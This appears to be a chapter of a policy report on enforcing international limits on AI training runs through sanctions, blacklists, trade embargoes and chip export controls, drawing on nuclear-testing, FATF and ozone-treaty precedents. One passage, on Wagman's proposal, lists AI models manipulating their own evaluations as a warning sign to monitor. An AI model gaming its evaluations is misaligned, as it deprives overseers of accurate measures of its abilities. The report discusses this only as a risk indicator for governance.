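An assessor should ask who would learn of a breach, whether they would act on it, and what they could withhold. A breach that angers many people may still do the violator little harm if none of them has anything the violator needs. The table applies these questions to a company that secretly breaks a limit on training runs and to a government that lets its drones choose human targets.

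| Audience | Would it learn of the breach? | Would it act? | What could it withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Some would know early | Perhaps, if many agreed and felt safe | Skilled work, silence |
| Business customers | Usually only from the press | Seldom, unless the breach threatened them | Revenue |
| Investors | From the press or company disclosures | Mostly if they expected fines or lost sales | New capital |
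| The company's home government | If it had inspectors or informants | Doubtful if it wanted to win a race | Contracts, permits, legal protection |
| Allies of the violating state | Possibly through intelligence | Reluctantly, given their own dependence | Bases, shared technology, support in later talks |
| Rivals of the violating state | Possibly through intelligence | Readily, though others might discount their claims | Trade, restraint of their own |

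Staff may be the group best able to hold a company to its promise, since they can learn of a breach first and are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. When it dropped that promise in February 2025, no protest on the same scale followed. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. Employees clearly have power when they act together, but the OpenAI staff used it to bring back a leader, so the case doesn't show that staff would do the same to defend a safety promise.

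The designers of a promise can make breaking it more damaging by arranging in advance for others to withhold something if it is broken. A large customer could insist on a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the company weakens its safety policy. Investors could release money in stages, each after an independent auditor has checked the company's conduct. A government could make the promise a condition of a contract and require a year's notice before any change to it. The notice period matters because the company could otherwise avoid a breach by rewriting its promise overnight.

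## Imposing economic sanctions after a breach

Governments can order customers, investors and allies to stop doing business with a violator, even if those groups see no reason to punish it themselves. Economic sanctions include freezing assets, imposing tariffs, banning loans or trade, and ending aid. Governments use them to change the violator's conduct, deter other states, or show that the rule still stands. A sanction can achieve one of these purposes and fail at another, so its success at each should be assessed separately.

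| Purpose | Evidence of success | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change the violator's conduct | It stops or reverses the breach | Governments often use force or diplomacy at the same time |
| Deter other states | States that could break the rule do not | Nobody can count the breaches that never happened |
| Show that the rule still stands | Other parties go on obeying it | They may have reasons of their own to obey |

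Showing that the rule still stands matters most when each party obeys only because the others do. Kaplow (2014) argues that in such cases states look at an agreement's track record before deciding whether to comply, and finds strong support for this in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules. An ignored breach may therefore encourage the next one, even if no penalty would have changed the first violator's behavior. But Kaplow tested the effect of past violations, not whether sanctions can undo it.

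### How often sanctions change conduct

The best-known estimate is that economic sanctions succeed about one time in three. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, according to *The Sanctions Dud* in The Wilson Quarterly. For sanctions that began after 1973, the rate was 24 per cent. The economists scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession could qualify.

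In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the same 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all the cases. He thought that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. He found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and considered three unclear. Elliott replied that sanctions can help even when they don't work alone, and Pape responded in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Hufbauer later conceded in an essay for Cato Unbound that success is "in the eye of the beholder".

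The two sides were largely answering different questions. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, and Pape asked whether they could replace force. When the violator has nuclear weapons, other states can't safely back sanctions with an attack, so Pape's lower figure is more relevant.

Sanctions also tend to work less often when they demand more. In the 2007 edition of their study, Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions achieved modest policy changes about half the time but stopped military adventures only about a fifth of the time. Stopping a forbidden training run that a government believes will decide its future is closer to stopping a military adventure. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) put the usual academic estimate of the success rate at 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20 per cent for most targeted ones,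 such as bans on luxury goods. It advised governments to do major damage at once, since a target can adapt to pressure that builds slowly.

A larger coalition doesn't reliably make sanctions more effective. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, reports that statistical tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Drezner attributes this to members of loose coalitions going back to trading with the target, which they are less likely to do when an international organisation supports the sanctions. This is another case of free-riding, so a coalition that intends to punish a breach needs some way to keep its own members from resuming trade.

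All these figures may understate what sanctions achieve, because a threat that works never becomes a sanction. Suppose that 100 governments consider breaking a rule, and that others credibly threaten sanctions. Sixty depend on the states making the threat and drop the idea. The other 40 go ahead and suffer sanctions, and 10 of those give in. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25 per cent, although the policy stopped 70 of the 100 governments. But some of the 60 might have obeyed anyway, so testing this argument requires evidence about states that never broke the rule.

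### Nuclear programmes that never started

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested whether sanctions deter states from seeking nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions on such states much more credible. If sanctions deter, the states that depended most on the United States should have started no new weapons programmes after that, while other states continued to start them. Miller found this pattern in a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Sanctions did not halt programmes already under way, and the regimes that still sought the bomb were isolated and had little to lose.

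Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. South Korea and Taiwan had begun work and gave it up under American pressure. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Both countries relied on the United States for defence as well as trade, so American threats put their security at risk as well as their exports.

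The Non-Proliferation Treaty had also taken effect in 1970, and countries under American protection had less need of their own bomb. But these explanations don't easily account for South Korea and Taiwan, which felt threatened enough to start weapons programs. Miller's finding suggests that sanctions are most effective before a breach, as a threat to states that need something from the country making it. American sanctions might therefore deter a middle-sized ally from a forbidden training run. There is much less reason to expect them to deter China, and they can't deter the United States, which won't sanction itself.

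The violator must also believe that sanctions will end if it complies. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief after a bargain, including export credits and clear rules on what business is legal again. He also suggests making relief depend on the nuclear issue alone, not on the target's other conduct. A reviewer of his later book, writing for ISSF, a security studies forum, warned that a new president may be tempted to undo the previous one's bargain, as happened with Iran.

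### The norm against nuclear testing

A nuclear test is the nearest parallel to a dangerous training run. Both help a state develop something that others fear and want to stop before anyone uses it. States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the half-century after 1945. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect.

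The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. It can't take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and only 35 have. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Even so, the five original nuclear powers have all declared testing moratoria since 1996, according to Rusten's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026).

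The treaty's monitoring network is already working, with more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned stations and laboratories ready. They record shock waves in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, told Kommersant's Elena Chernenko that Russia still runs the 32 on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. The network can detect any explosion above a threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). At known test sites, monitors may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes because scientists can compare new signals with old ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

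The organisation will not have the right to inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia.

### What happened to the states that tested

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Pakistan knew that American law required sanctions but tested anyway because its main rival had just done so. The United States began easing the sanctions within months.

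| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| May 1998 | The United States ends most aid, arms sales and government credit to India, and then to Pakistan. Japan freezes new aid to both |
| June 1998 | The Security Council condemns the tests but orders no sanctions |
| November 1998 | The United States eases its sanctions and stops opposing emergency loans to Pakistan |
| September 2001 | The United States lifts most remaining sanctions as it seeks partners after the 11 September attacks |
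| September 2008 | The main nuclear exporters agree to sell India civilian technology, although it has kept its weapons |

Pakistan, which was short of foreign currency, came close to default, while India's much larger economy kept growing. Neither country gave up its weapons or signed the treaty, so the sanctions failed to reverse the breach. Neither has tested again, but fear of more sanctions is only one possible reason. For India, another is that a test would endanger the nuclear trade it gained in 2008. The episode set a discouraging example for other states, because it suggested that a state could expect forgiveness in little more than three years if a great power needed it.

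North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions until they banned most of the country's main exports and limited its oil imports. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) report in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that North Korea kept making material for warheads, but that pressure had some limited success when it came with economic and political incentives. Under a 1994 agreement, for instance, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors, until the agreement collapsed in 2002. The country has not tested since 2017, but that may be because it had learned what it needed. By then it also did nearly all its trade with China, which did not want the country to collapse.

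The moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted among the largest powers because the United States has little to gain from ending it, rather than because of sanctions. The United States has the most test data, having carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992, while China carried out only 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who say that if the United States tested again, others would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The leading AI developer has no such reason to stop, because each large training run can produce a more capable model than the last.

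### The strains of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials left it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Later that autumn, in a UN General Assembly committee, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna.

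On 6 February 2026, the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia had expired the day before, as Hansler and Atwood note in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. American officials said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* describes this as exploding the device inside a special vessel in an underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves that reach the sensors.

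The network had recorded two small events, but Floyd said they were far below 500 tonnes and that nobody could confidently identify the cause from the network's data alone. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the charge an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" American tests, according to Newswav's *United States alleges 2020 Chinese nuclear test as Beijing rejects ‘unfounded’ claim*. The contested claim became a catalyst for Trump's push to test, as Taylor and Cadell (2026) report in *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test*. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but the treaty that provides for inspections is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

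The United States has since tried to get better at detecting hidden nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives conducted for this purpose. In late 2026, Floyd warned in Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power could set off a domino effect. Russia has said it would test if the United States did.

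The norm has therefore lasted three decades without a treaty in force, and its worst strain so far has come from an alleged breach too small for others to confirm. Limits on training would be open to the same kind of dispute. If inspectors could reliably detect only runs above a certain size, a government could accuse its rival of a smaller one and use the suspicion to justify resuming its own runs.

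### Banks as punishers

An organisation with no power to punish can still cause others to punish. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing that are not legally binding. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, and their peers assess their compliance, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026).

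A country that does badly gets an observation period, usually a year, to fix the problems. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the FATF puts a country that doesn't fix them on a grey list if it is cooperating and may put it on a black list if it is not. Grey-listing doesn't itself restrict any transaction, but foreign banks respond by checking customers from that country more closely or closing accounts, which makes moving money across the border more expensive.

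In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse explains how such a list can push a government to comply. Banks and investors use the list to identify risky countries and restrict capital to them, and the government changes its policy to get the capital back. She finds that this works only when markets regard the listing organisation as a credible judge and the listed country is competing for their money. Her 2022 book *The Bankers' Blacklist* describes how the FATF enlisted the world's banks in this way.

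The size of the effect is uncertain. An International Monetary Fund study by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP. But a working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reported results that cast doubt on whether market pressure explains the lists' influence. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* points out that all such estimates are difficult because banks may react during the evaluation, before the listing whose effect researchers are trying to measure.

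Banks care about the list for legal as well as market reasons. Their regulators can fine them for handling dirty money, and in 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion to the United States for violating its sanctions. National governments with courts back the list, above all the US government, which controls the dollar. Anthropic's customers showed no sign of leaving when it weakened its pledge, so a similar list of reckless AI developers would probably have little effect until regulators made it risky to lend to those developers or insure them.

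The FATF's lists have been weakest against a great power. The Economist's *How strongmen abuse tools for fighting financial crime* says three countries were on the black list, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, and adds that autocrats use the FATF's vague standards against their critics. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine and reaffirmed the suspension in February 2026, according to Berman and Byrne's podcast *FATF Plenary Outcomes, Crypto Crime Trends & Regulatory Developments*. But it had not blacklisted Russia, despite Ukraine's requests, because it decides by consensus and several members objected.

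### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's group on risk, wants to adapt this model to AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposed that panels of experts from governments and companies judge whether both are meeting agreed goals. Governments and companies would get access to markets if they complied and face rising costs if they didn't. She thought an understanding between the United States and China was essential but not sufficient, and wanted a wider coalition, such as the G20, to sustain the pressure.

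In September, Wagman (2026) added a mechanism for the two rivals in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She argues that they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and on the warning signs. When those signs show that danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development work would slow or stop. For compliance to serve each side's interests, cheating would have to be likely enough to be discovered and harmful enough to the cheater.

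A government doesn't have to trust a rival if it can detect and punish cheating. If the rival would gain 10 by cheating and has a one in four chance of being caught, a penalty above 40 is enough to deter it. If the chance is three in four, a penalty of about 14 is enough. Better detection can therefore replace harsher sanctions, which suits an agreement between two countries that can hardly afford to cut off trade with each other.

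The warning signs are a weaker part of the plan. Wagman suggests watching how much AI research AI systems do on their own, whether models try to manipulate their evaluations, and whether they are moving quickly towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. A rival can't see any of these from outside. It might notice an unusual rise in computing, which is also on her list, but the parties would first have to agree on what counts as unusual. Companies would have a reason not to admit to warning signs, and Anthropic had such a reason under its old policy.

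David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects the whole approach. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is right that the two countries have no verification system in place, but his claim is too strong as a permanent judgement, since Harack and colleagues set out workable ways to verify some agreements on AI.

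The FATF's cycle of evaluation, observation and listing also takes years, which is too slow for the earlier example, where the violator finishes its training run in 100 days. The cycle would suit the routine parts of Wagman's plan, such as checking whether each country has licensing laws and inspectors. For a run already in progress, the parties would need alarms and a response agreed in advance.

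Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, expected small groups of like-minded states to keep their own military AI within their values and to use sanctions, prosecutions, espionage and covert action against rivals that misused theirs. Such groups could form without Chinese or Russian consent, though the states they punished might not accept that any rule existed.

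### What the law allows

Many sanctions need no legal justification. Unless a treaty says otherwise, a government may end aid, refuse a loan or stop selling weapons whenever it likes. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it made up much of the American response to the 1998 tests. A countermeasure, such as suspending a trade treaty, would normally be illegal, but the law excuses it as a response to another state's breach. *The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018) treats outcasting as a new name for this old practice and argues that it needs international control.

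The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for countermeasures in 2001. An injured state may take countermeasures to make the violator comply, but not simply to punish it. The injured state must normally demand compliance first and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible.

The law is less certain for states that the breach has not directly injured. If the violator owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, any of those states may demand that it stop. The Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures, and said only that its rules did not affect their right to take "lawful measures". Practice has since moved towards allowing such countermeasures. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although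 Russia had attacked Ukraine, not them. Some lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure on behalf of the injured state, while others still deny that the law permits this.

The doubt about whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures matters for both AI norms, because a secret training run or an autonomous attack may directly injure only one state, or none. A countermeasure also requires a breach of a legal duty. If the Trump-Xi understanding is only political, other states could respond to a breach with retorsion but not countermeasures. Negotiators of a binding agreement could remove much of the doubt by stating that a forbidden run injures every party and listing the obligations each party may then suspend.

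## Withholding chips, machines and market access

Sanctions and countermeasures respond to a breach, but an embargo (a refusal to supply goods or services) can also begin before anyone has broken a rule. Governments use embargoes for three purposes, and the purpose determines when an embargo should start and stop.

| Purpose | When supply stops | When supply should resume |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a breach | After the breach | When the violator obeys again |
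| Deny the means for a breach | Before any breach | When the danger has passed |
| Make joining an agreement worthwhile | When the agreement takes effect | As soon as an outsider joins |

A government can withhold chips to make a dangerous training run impossible or to influence how a rival behaves, but these purposes conflict. To prevent the run, it has to refuse the rival chips however well the rival behaves, which leaves it little to withhold if the rival behaves badly. If it sells chips as a reward for good behaviour, the rival can keep them and use them in a later breach.

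### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol is the best model of an embargo that gives countries a reason to join. Its parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty by January 1990, and exports to those countries by January 1993. The rule, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, lets the parties exempt a country that reports its data and fully obeys the limits, even if it hasn't joined.

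Protecting the ozone layer starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but the economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade restrictions make each remaining country prefer to join the treaty once enough others have.

Suppose 20 equal countries use the chemicals. A country that gives them up loses 6 a year and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone is 5 worse off, but if all 20 act, each is 14 better off. Now suppose treaty members trade these goods only with one another, and trade with each partner is worth 1 a year. The table leaves out the benefit a country gets from other countries' restraint, because it gets that benefit whether or not it joins the treaty.

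| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 19 |
| 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 13 | 8 | 6 |
| 19 | 14 | 0 |

The tipping point in this example is 12 members. Beyond that, free-riding loses money, and each new member makes staying out worse for the states still outside. With fewer members, states don't want to join before others do. The Montreal Protocol addressed this reluctance by taking effect only after at least 11 states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. In the example, a treaty that took effect with 14 members would leave each of them better off inside than out.

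A ban on trade usually hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might not believe a threat to impose one. Barrett thinks they believed this one because of leakage. If members stopped making the chemicals while outsiders carried on, customers would switch to the outsiders' factories. A ban on imports kept those customers for the members' own companies, which gave members a selfish reason to apply it. Barrett (2008) says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat worked without the parties ever having to carry it out. When Russia looked likely to miss its limits, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that worked too.

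Several other conditions helped the ozone treaty's trade rule work. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 towards poorer countries' costs, which made the threat of trade restrictions fairer and easier to accept. Ozone loss harmed everyone, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements.

Limits on dangerous training runs would have fewer of these advantages. If restraint left a country 20 worse off instead of 5, it would stay out even after all 19 others had joined. A government that expects a powerful model to decide its future may see restraint as that large a loss. Leakage would also create industry support for only half of an AI embargo. A ban on importing AI services from countries without limits would protect domestic developers that obey them, but a ban on exporting chips would reduce chipmakers' sales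 and give them a strong reason to lobby against it.

### Who controls the chip supply chain

Chips are still the obvious thing to withhold, because a handful of companies control each stage of making them. A designer such as Nvidia sends its chip plans to a factory, which uses light to print the circuits onto silicon. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet light, and the machines that produce it need exceptionally smooth mirrors. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle.

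| Stage | Who controls it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies, mostly using American software | Huawei and others design their own AI chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | SMIC makes AI chips without the most advanced machines |
| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands, the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Older imported machines and a prototype of its own |
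| Optics | Zeiss in Germany, which makes ASML's mirrors | No proven equivalent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Chinese makers are behind but catching up |
| Rare earths and related metals | China, which dominates refining | In control |

The United States claims authority over much of the chip supply chain, though it doesn't own most of it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that American foreign direct product rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology, including some chipmaking equipment. A Dutch or Japanese company may therefore need an American licence to sell its own machine to China. American companies also depend on foreign suppliers, and would have few advanced chips to sell or withhold without Dutch machines, German mirrors, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory.

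Refusing to sell a buyer finished chips limits its computing power within months. If the buyer is refused lithography machines instead, the full effect may take years. Neither refusal would stop a training run already under way.

### Four years of changing controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since 2022.

| Date | What the United States did |
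|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits on chips and extended licensing to 43 countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more organisations |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April to July 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then agreed to grant licences |
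| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres |

The first limits, set in 2022, covered chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon made versions for China with slower links. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS then replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker for training but good at running finished models.

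The December 2024 rules extended controls further up the supply chain, to memory (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). President Trump then loosened the controls on chips, although in late 2025 he still refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. His administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set quotas for many countries, before companies had to comply with it.

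Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips for some data centres, wherever they are. It applies if the data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

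This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, so a developer can't get around it by using numbers with fewer bits. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. That many H100s would take more than 50 years to complete the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in the earlier example, so the rule restricts far more than the largest training runs.

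BIS anticipated several ways around the rule. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together and covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts against the sale. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Such restrictions would resemble Axelrod's metanorm, under which those who fail to punish violators are punished themselves, but they would protect an American rule rather than a shared one.

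The rule gives precise numbers, but how it applies to past conduct is less clear. BIS once advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. A data centre operator that relied on the old advice could find that it had been breaking the law for three years. Companies that expect such changes may comply out of caution, but the changes give them little guidance about which conduct is wrong.

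### What the controls have done

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. That figure is very uncertain, since their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If it is right, it is nearly as many chips as the example run needs, though they went to many buyers rather than to one large data centre.

The controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips, of a type designed for China with slower links between chips. V3 performed nearly as well as leading American models.

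The effect of the controls on the gap is hard to isolate because American companies also had more money and a head start. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies by limiting how many models they can train and how many customers they can serve. A seven-month lag is still a weak defence against a forbidden training run, though it might give other governments time to respond if they noticed the run early.

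Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95 per cent to roughly zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). American policy caused only part of that fall. Beijing also told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which reduces the influence the United States can gain by withholding them.

China's own production is growing from a low base. A senior US export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced a working chip. The United States has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, according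 to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Companies that switch suppliers because of trade restrictions may not switch back when governments lift them. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) summarises a study of the 2018-19 trade conflict, which found that American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Many companies have little reason to reverse a switch they have already paid for. Chinese companies that adapt their software to Huawei's chips will be in much the same position.

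### China's counter-controls

China responded with its own embargo, on raw materials. In 2024 it supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, which manufacturers use in power and radio electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, just after the new American controls on memory chips, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

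In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets that contain them. In October it announced further rules that copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product from a third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the product's value. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and a ban on selling China critical software.

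Both sides then backed down. After Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, China suspended its newest controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed ones, and cut its tariffs. China has since extended its pauses for shorter periods, to 10 January 2027 for the October 2025 measures and to 27 January for the gallium ban. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that general licensing and a ban on sales for American military use remain in force.

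This episode is the best available evidence of what would happen if the United States withheld chips to punish a Chinese breach. China would probably withhold rare earths, and American carmakers and arms manufacturers would press for a deal. The two governments might reach one quickly, without establishing whether there had been a breach. Stockpiles and new mines could weaken China's threat, but Western projects to replace Chinese supplies are likely to take years.

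### Leverage or punishment

An embargo can punish a breach only if the target would have avoided the embargo by complying. Suppose China would lose 20 units a year without access to the best chips. If the United States were 90 per cent likely to refuse them after a breach and 80 per cent likely to refuse them anyway, a breach would raise China's expected loss only from 16 to 18. The embargo would burden China heavily but do little to deter a breach. If compliance cut the chance of refusal to 10 per cent, a breach would raise the expected loss from 2 to 18, making the deterrent eight times as strong.

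The American controls look more like the first case. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* justified the 2023 rules by the threat from China's military modernisation. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said that year's package was meant to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. China couldn't have ended either set of controls by keeping a promise about AI safety. The United States also loosened its controls for reasons unrelated to any norm, as when it allowed China to buy the H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue.

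The United States released its remote-access rule on a Monday in November 2026. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That Thursday, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. If the United States withheld chips a month later because China had broken an AI agreement, officials in Beijing and other governments could easily take it for another move in the trade war.

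Supporters of the controls reply that the United States needs leverage before it can bargain. A government that expects to win a race has no reason to agree to end it, and China would have a much better chance of winning if it could buy as many chips as its rivals. Lifting the controls before negotiations would give away something the United States could trade for a limit on training. Governments likewise scrap weapons as part of an arms treaty rather than before one.

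That is a good argument against lifting the controls for nothing, but it doesn't show that they are leading towards an agreement. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has offered to lift them in exchange for a limit on dangerous training runs, and without such an offer the controls give China no reason to accept a limit. Each tightening also makes Chinese officials less likely to believe that an agreement would end the controls. The leverage is shrinking as China builds its own industry, so the United States can't wait indefinitely to use it.

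To use its controls to support a norm, the United States would have to say publicly which chips it would supply again, and in return for what conduct. It could, for example, license a fixed number of chips for each data centre that admits inspectors, or sell only chips suited to running finished models. It would also have to keep those licences out of disputes over soybeans and tariffs, as Miller advises for relief from nuclear sanctions. Controls on military technology could continue separately, as long as both sides knew which controls were tied to the norm.

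### Two plans for conditional access

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies, so the organisation's inspectors would not need to see leading developers' secrets. Participating countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

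The plan's best feature is a rule that a country must enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. This makes punishing a violator the default, so governments would have to act together to avoid it rather than to carry it out. The rule directly addresses second-order free-riding, in which countries leave the enforcement to others, provided that members would withdraw the certificate of a country that failed to enforce them. They would find this hardest with the United States or China, for the reasons that kept the Financial Action Task Force from blacklisting Russia.

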